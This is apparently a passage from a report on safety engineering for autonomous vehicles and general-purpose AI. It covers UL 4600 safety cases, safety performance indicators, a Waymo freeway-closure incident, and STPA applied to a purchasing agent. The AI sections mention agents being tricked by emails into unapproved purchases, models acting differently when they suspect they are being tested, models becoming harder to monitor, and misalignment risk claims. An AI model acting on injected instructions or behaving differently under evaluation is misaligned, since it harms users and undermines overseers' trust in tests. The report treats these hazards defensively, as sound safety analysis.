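Every safety case also needs an independent assessor, who may work for the same company. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, under the first edition this person mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assessed its technical substance. Koopman (2022) explains that since the second edition the independent assessor examines the substance as well. If a developer has ignored a prompt, the safety case does not meet the requirement to consider all of them. The assessor can address this in the assessment report, which gives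 the degree of conformance, but has no power to keep the car off the road.

### How an incident becomes a prompt

A developer can add a lesson to its own hazard log the day after an incident, and UL expects teams to extend the standard's prompt lists for their own product. The shared lists in the standard change more slowly. Anyone can register as a stakeholder and take part in a revision, but a panel of industry, academic, consumer and government members votes on the text.

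One candidate is a crash that Koopman and Widen describe. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit the person. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. The company presented this as a freak event, but the lesson could be stated in one line: after a collision, a vehicle should establish where the injured person is before it moves. The crash happened in October 2023, seven months after the third edition, so any prompt written in response has to wait for a fourth. According to the FAQ page, new editions were expected every year or two, but by June 2026 more than three years had passed since the third.

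### One log entry, from hazard to reopening

UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators (SPIs) to keep the log current between editions. An SPI compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to one claim in the safety case. Ratiu and colleagues distinguish lagging SPIs, which count events such as crashes, from leading SPIs, which track signs of trouble before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging SPIs alone.

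Three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California on November 5, 2026, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The log entry below is an invented example of how this incident could be recorded. The mapping of the incident to UL 4600 is this report's, not Waymo's or the state's.

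| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Car drives into a closed section of freeway where people may be working |
| Claim | No more than one incursion per 10 million freeway miles |
| Evidence | AMLAS results for the model that recognises cones and signs; replays of recorded closures |
| SPI | Incursions per 10 million freeway miles across the fleet, with a threshold of one |
| Violated SPI | Three cars enter the same closure on one day |
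| Reopened entry | Status goes back to "open"; cars stay off freeways while engineers look for the cause |

Whether the SPI is violated depends on how the developer counts incursions. Suppose the fleet drives one million freeway miles a week and only just meets the claim. The chance of at least one incursion in a given week is then about 10%, so a single incursion is weak evidence against the claim. If incursions were independent, the chance of three or more would be about one in 6,500, and the claim would look false. But three cars in the same closure probably made the same mistake for the same reason. The developer could count this as one event because it happened in one closure, or as three because each car could have hit a worker. The developer needs to choose the counting method beforehand, or it will be tempted to pick the more comfortable one afterwards.

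A leading SPI could have given an earlier warning. The fleet might record how far ahead each car recognises a closure, with the threshold set well above the car's stopping distance. Repeated late recognition would violate this SPI before any car drove into a closure.

Ratiu and colleagues divide the possible responses into changes to the safety case and its SPIs, changes to operations, and changes to the system, including its training data. Operational changes range from lowering speeds to grounding the fleet. In the Waymo case, the first large change came from a regulator. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit on November 11, after its cars repeatedly entered work zones and a video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped freeway rides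 in every market. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas.

In the invented log, the entry would stay open until engineers had found the cause, changed the software and collected evidence for the new version. They would also revise the SPI if the old one had missed something. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the SPIs themselves, for example by checking whether a violation recurs after the response to it. That check seems especially useful here because this was Waymo's second freeway pause of 2026, and if both pauses had the same cause, the first response did not work.

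In 2024, Koopman and Widen had already listed closed roads among the recurring troubles of robotaxis, so completeness was probably not the problem. Their examples included a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. They also suggested keeping robotaxis off a road where another has just got stuck. A similar rule for closures might have limited the incident to one car.

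### A good average and a specific failure

Koopman and Widen observe that Waymo presents its safety mainly as a comparison with human drivers, an approach called positive risk balance. They also warn that a fair baseline is hard to establish. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash for every five that human drivers would have had on the same trips.

That would be a strong argument for keeping the cars on the road. Injury crashes are the harm people most want to prevent, and the count includes crashes caused by hazards that nobody had logged. If the comparison is sound, removing the cars would move many passengers into vehicles that crash more often. A regulator that suspended a fleet after every alarming video could easily cause more injuries than it prevented.

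Koopman and Widen accept that net risk matters but argue that it is not enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated driving halves total road deaths while pedestrian deaths double. For example, if 100 people died before, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would die now, including 40 pedestrians. This shifts risk from people in vehicles to pedestrians. Koopman and Widen would treat such an outcome as a possible breach of a safety constraint, a limit that must hold even if total deaths fall. They also want cars to obey the rules that apply to human drivers, even if breaking one would reduce crashes. US regulators already act on specific defects. One recall concerned a driving automation system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

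The freeway closures also support their argument. A car that enters a closure and hits nobody may still have endangered road workers, but it adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, so the average does not reflect that danger until a car hits one of them. The average for the whole fleet also may not hold on freeways, which were open to the cars in only some areas.

The crash average is better evidence on whether a city should have robotaxis at all, while the specific failure better shows what engineers must fix and where the cars shouldn't drive until they have fixed it. California's order fits this division because it closed the freeways to Waymo but left its city service running. Constraints that increase total deaths are harder to judge. Koopman and Widen would allow them, but their proposed definitions don't include a rule for deciding how many extra deaths are acceptable to uphold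 a constraint, or whose constraint prevails when two conflict.

### Gaps in the list and errors in the argument

UL describes its own requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and a list of prompts can contain only what somebody has thought of. SPIs partly compensate for this, because an SPI on all injuries will pick up harm from hazards missing from the log, including the unknown scenarios of ISO 21448. Ratiu and colleagues suggest an alert for any loss that occurs without a violation of a lower-level SPI, since the existing indicators gave no warning of it. But someone may already be hurt by then. Ratiu and colleagues also concede that a claim can be false while its SPI stays within the threshold, and that a safety case may be too large for every important claim to have an SPI.

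A complete safety case can also be wrong. UL's snow example includes an exclusion, a fallback and evidence that the fallback will be rare. But snow affects the whole fleet at once. If 500 cars stop in their lanes on the same afternoon, they may block ambulances across a city, and a calculation based on occasional stops by single cars would not account for this. Koopman and Widen report mass strandings from other causes, such as an overloaded phone network, and 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department said robotaxis had interfered with its work. An assessor who only checked that each claim had evidence would pass the snow argument, but one who knew about the strandings might not. This is a good reason for the second edition's change to the assessor's role.

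Conformance to UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A developer does not have to publish its safety case or announce that it conforms, and the standard itself provides no special certificate. "The only people that know about it are the people in the room," Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech. Koopman and Widen also warn that companies interested mainly in compliance will interpret a standard's definitions in whichever way costs least. The assessor's independence therefore matters a great deal. Koopman recommends an outside assessor, which would give the public more reason to trust the result than an in-house one.

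### Who uses UL 4600, and alongside what

This privacy makes it hard to know how many developers used UL 4600 in 2025 and 2026. The panel that approved the first edition included people from Argo AI, Aurora, Intel, Nissan and Uber, but their membership does not show that their companies conform. There are clearer signs of practical interest. Ratiu and colleagues include engineers from Volkswagen's self-driving and software companies, and Wagner and Carlan (2024) say in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety cases have been best practice for autonomous vehicles since UL 4600 came out. UL Solutions, a commercial company separate from the standard's publisher, sells help with UL 4600 safety cases.

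Developers can combine UL 4600 with ISO/TS 5083 (2025), a specification for designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems for road vehicles. The third edition of UL 4600 predates ISO/TS 5083, but it accepts work done under other standards as part of a safety case and names ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A team could therefore follow ISO/TS 5083 while building and testing the car, cite the results as evidence, and then use the UL 4600 prompts to look for hazards it had missed. A team that conformed to ISO/TS 5083 would still need this last step, because UL 4600 requires an argument about the risk of the whole product, whatever other standards the team has followed.

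## Applying these methods to general-purpose AI

ISO 21448, AMLAS and UL 4600 all start from a product with a stated task, such as driving on certain roads. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, has no single intended task or setting. The same model may be used in a coding tool, a customer-service line and a personal agent, and its developer may know little about how any of these products work.

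### A log entry for an unapproved purchase

Suppose a company sells a personal agent that runs on such a model and can send email and make purchases. The invented log entry below covers one hazard, a purchase the user has not approved, and shows how much a safety engineer could fill in.

| Field | Entry | Can the engineer fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Agent buys something the user has not approved | Yes |
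| Possible harm | User loses money | Yes |
| Functional insufficiency | Model mistakes something it reads for an instruction to buy | Yes |
| Triggering conditions | Newsletter says "reorder now"; user says "that one looks good" while comparing two items | Only with examples |
| ODD | Any request, any email, any shop | In name only |
| Control | Payment service holds each order until the user confirms item, seller and price | Yes |
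| ML safety requirement | Model makes this mistake at most once in *N* messages | Not with a justified *N* |
| SPI | Upheld complaints about unapproved purchases per 10,000 orders | Yes, but the threshold is a guess |

The ML safety requirement is the hardest part to apply. For the stop-sign detector in the AMLAS example, engineers divided the acceptable number of missed signs by the number of signs the car would meet. Suppose a company will accept one mistaken order per user every ten years, before counting any help from the confirmation step. A user who receives one message a day that could pass for an instruction to buy needs a model that errs at most once in 3,650 such messages. Someone in a purchasing department who receives 100 a day is sold the same agent but needs a model that errs at most once in 365,000.

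Testing to the stricter figure is possible in principle. The formula for event-free driving requires about 1.1 million messages without an error for 95% confidence, and running a million messages through a model is much easier than driving 30 million km. But the messages must be a fair sample of what the agent will meet, and nobody has such a sample for every inbox and every shop. Some senders will also reword a message until it tricks the agent, so errors won't arrive at the constant average rate that the formula assumes. ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks, yet an attacker's email and a pushy newsletter can trigger the same functional insufficiency. Test evidence is weaker still when a model suspects that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of its model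 Claude Mythos 5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that overseeing models in use is getting harder too.

The SPI depends on users paying attention, so it is harder than it looks. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) notes that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to them. If a user clicks "yes" without reading, the log still records an approval, and the user may never complain. The company could add a leading SPI that counts how often users refuse an order at the confirmation step. A falling count could mean that the model has improved or that users have stopped reading. To tell which, the company could occasionally show a deliberately wrong order, with no payment attached, and check whether the user refuses it.

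### Where the entry breaks down

The ODD in the table excludes nothing, so it cannot help the engineer decide which triggering conditions to look for or when to stop looking. A driverless car whose ODD excludes snow can stop when snow falls, but an agent whose ODD is "any request, any email, any shop" has no comparable point at which to stop.

The ML safety requirement fails for a related reason. AMLAS derives it from safety requirements on a whole system. Paterson and colleagues (2025) insist that safety claims make sense only for a particular system, environment and set of hazards, though they say their paper is mainly about traditional components, not generative models. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single system to derive requirements from. The company selling the agent does have a system but usually cannot retrain the model, so it could ask for one error in 365,000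 messages and have no way to achieve it.

Other harms depend on what the user intends. Suppose the user asks for a small GPS tracker and confirms the order. The agent behaves the same way whether the tracker is for a suitcase or an ex-partner's car. The user approved the purchase, so the log entry above does not cover it, and every part of the agent has met its specification. ISO 21448 addresses foreseeable misuse, but its typical case is a driver who stops paying attention rather than one who wants to hurt somebody.

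*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety from alignment, which much AI research treats as the same thing. Alignment means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf regards it as a kind of system requirement, because it concerns what the system is supposed to do. Safety engineers also have to ask whom the system could harm while doing it. If a stalker asks an agent to buy a tracker, for example, the agent is more dangerous if it understands the stalker's wishes perfectly than if it buys the wrong tracker.

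### An operating domain for each use

Khlaaf proposes defining an ODD for general-purpose models. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements, not a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf similarly wants companies to assess risk separately for each intended use of a model. They would describe each use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the "vector" or part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the assets at stake.

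The assessors then work through combinations of these and record each hazard and its trigger event in a table. In the example of a skin-cancer classifier, the application is health, the trigger event is use on non-white skin, and the vector is training data that represents these patients poorly. The potential effect is a greater risk of missed cancer.

This would help with the purchase. If the company sold the agent for household shopping only, it could survey some households, estimate how many misleading messages they receive and calculate a value for *N*. It could also exclude some goods. However, the product would be less general, which companies may resist when they are selling generality.

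The analysis would still take a lot of work. Khlaaf wants assessors to go through all the categories and subcategories and consider how they interact. Counting only the main entries on the baseline lists, a single application has 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations. Most will be irrelevant to household shopping, but somebody has to decide which ones matter. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods out of scope, so the method can organise the hazards but not show how probable they are.

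A written operating domain protects people only if the agent refuses requests outside it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) discusses detectors that flag when a system has left its operating domain. A detector built with machine learning also makes errors, and its measured error rate holds only if the test data resemble the out-of-domain situations it will meet in use. The report finds that nobody can check such assumptions before deployment. Its examples come mostly from vision and robotics, but the problem seems at least as bad for an agent, since a user can describe a business purchase as a household one.

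The National Academies also find that systems in open worlds need an "outer loop", in which engineers detect new situations, collect data and retrain. A company that sells an agent built on a rented model can detect new situations, but may have to leave the retraining to the model's developer. The academies also conclude that today's ML components are not dependable enough for safety-critical use, because the statistics behind them give too little weight to rare events. They propose redesigning components to keep a verified accuracy throughout their operating domain. That target is demanding for a stop-sign detector, and it isn't clear what meeting it would mean for a model without a bounded domain.

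### Starting from unsafe actions

Analysts can take Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) further with the agent, because they can begin without an error rate for the model. They first list the losses that the people affected want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and an unapproved purchase fits both this definition and the broader one. The analysts then draw a control structure, which is a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what feedback is returned. A controller can be a person, a team or a model.

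For every command, they ask how it could cause a hazard in four ways. Applied to the agent's command to place an order, the questions might give these answers, which are again invented:

| The command is... | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | Agent fails to reorder medicine the user asked for |
| Given | Agent orders an item the user was only asking about |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Agent orders before the user's confirmation arrives |
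| Given for the wrong duration | Agent keeps renewing a subscription the user has cancelled |

Finally, analysts write loss scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might happen, and use them to set requirements. The missing medicine is a useful find because the original log entry could have made it more likely. If the payment service holds every order until the user confirms it, a user who is ill and not checking messages may run out of medicine. To prevent this, the engineer might let repeat prescriptions through without a new confirmation.

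Doshi and colleagues apply an adapted STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting, and the agent reveals the reason for the clash when it emails a colleague to move the meeting. They derive a requirement to leave private information out of such emails, then turn it into a rule that software outside the model can enforce. In a formal model of the agent's tools, an analyser found leaks without such rules and none with them. This is strong evidence for the rules, but the guarantee depends on correct labels, because the software will let the agent include the appointment's title in the email if someone has labelled it as public.

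The confirmation step for purchases works the same way. A payment service can reject every order without a matching confirmation whatever the value of *N*, so the engineer could do without a precise ML safety requirement for this hazard. Emails are harder to control, because no simple rule separates an honest sales pitch from a fraudulent one. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a specific task because, they argue, a wide scope makes precise safety requirements difficult to state.

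### What STPA would cost a developer

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) argues that AI developers should try STPA. Mylius applies it to an AI agent working inside an AI company and finds technical, human and organisational causes of harm. The paper concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, and lets engineers trace each requirement back to a loss. Mylius sees it as a complement to developers' existing evaluations and capability thresholds, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

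The main evidence on how much effort these methods take is a pilot at Google, in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to service reliability. According to Google's account, finding the defects earlier would probably have let the company prevent at least four major incidents. That would be a large benefit for the effort. However, one of the account's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and keeping an online service running is a better understood problem than predicting what a language model will do.

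Mylius recommends a small trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat model. People who already work in system safety would need a few weeks of training first. The analysts would then compare the new loss scenarios with what the company's current methods had found, and weigh them against the hours spent. The argument for STPA depends on this comparison. Even a successful trial would not produce a probability of harm, because STPA is qualitative. Mylius defends the qualitative approach by pointing out that data on severe AI harms are sparse.

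The paper also suggests that language models could do more of the analysis, since STPA breaks it into small tasks that people can check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools. It identifies hazards including unlogged model calls and tampered system descriptions that steer the analysis. A developer that automated its hazard analysis would therefore need log entries for the tool as well.

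### Safety cases that begin too late

Several AI developers have included safety cases in their policies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the research behind these safety cases takes the term from safety engineering but follows too little of its practice. Habli also co-wrote AMLAS.

Their main complaint is that the typical frontier safety case justifies a finished model on the grounds that its developer has tested it and found nothing bad enough to prevent release. They contrast this with aerospace, where engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft safe to fly, and tests are only one part of the argument. They want developers to start with hazard analysis and maintain the safety case from early development until they retire the model. Hazard logs would track what still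 needs mitigation, and a named risk owner would decide whether to accept each residual risk.

Applying these methods to general-purpose AI also raises the question of which harms count. In their influential 2024 paper on AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues define catastrophe in terms of "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". If ten million people each lost $100 to a mistaken order once every ten years, the total would be $100 million a year. A safety case with that threshold would exclude this hazard, even though it would probably concern a consumer-protection agency.

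Clymer and colleagues' best reply to this criticism is that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions" and that others could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. A later AISI paper by Hilton and colleagues does discuss steps during development, though Feakins and colleagues find the treatment thin. Developers also have a practical reason to rely on late evidence. An engineer can calculate much of a wing's strength before building it, whereas developers often discover what a general-purpose model can do only by testing it after training.

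This explains why testing has such a large role, but developers still need an early log, and Feakins and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point. For example, a developer decides before training whether to filter information about weapons out of the data, and could record in the log the reasons for that decision and what the filter failed to remove.

Their own proposal is weaker on requirements. They acknowledge that deriving safety requirements is one of the most significant challenges, because frontier AI lacks the established standards other industries use. In their brief example on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they name a cause in the training data, a training method to reduce the risk and a second method for the remaining risk. They do not give an acceptable level of risk or a way to measure whether the model has reached it. The shopping agent's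 *N* was missing for much the same reason.

### Threat models compared with a hazard log

Developers mostly organise this work around threat models, which are accounts of how a model could contribute to severe harm. Mylius examined the safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI published in 2024 and 2025. The frameworks set capability thresholds and commit each company to particular protections when a model reaches one. The companies identified risks through expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, and none described a systematic method.

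Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more of the structure of a safety case. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, argues from eight numbered claims, then assesses specific pathways to harm and lists limitations. One supporting claim is that training is somewhat unlikely to have produced pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. The argument therefore covers the model's development as well as tests of the finished model, which partly answers Feakins and colleagues.

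Another of the eight claims, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a claim of completeness, which UL 4600's prompt elements help an assessor check. Experts in a workshop can think of many possibilities, but unless they use a shared list or a systematic search, an outsider has difficulty telling which others they rejected and which they never considered.

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a short list of risks that all signatories developing the most capable models agree to always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to look for other risks of comparable scale and to develop scenarios for each one they identify. This is closer to hazard analysis than an unstructured workshop is, and the scenarios could serve as the "causes" column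 of a log. But the listed risks are broad categories, far less specific than a UL 4600 prompt about black tyre treads on a black road.

Both approaches also begin with very large harms, whereas a hazard log begins with a product and includes smaller harms too. An unapproved purchase would be unlikely to appear in a frontier threat model or to count as a systemic risk under the code, so the company that sells the agent has to log it. That company needs to know the model's weaknesses, and the developer of a general-purpose model could give companies that build on it a list of known insufficiencies, as ISO/PAS 8800 requires for AI components in cars.
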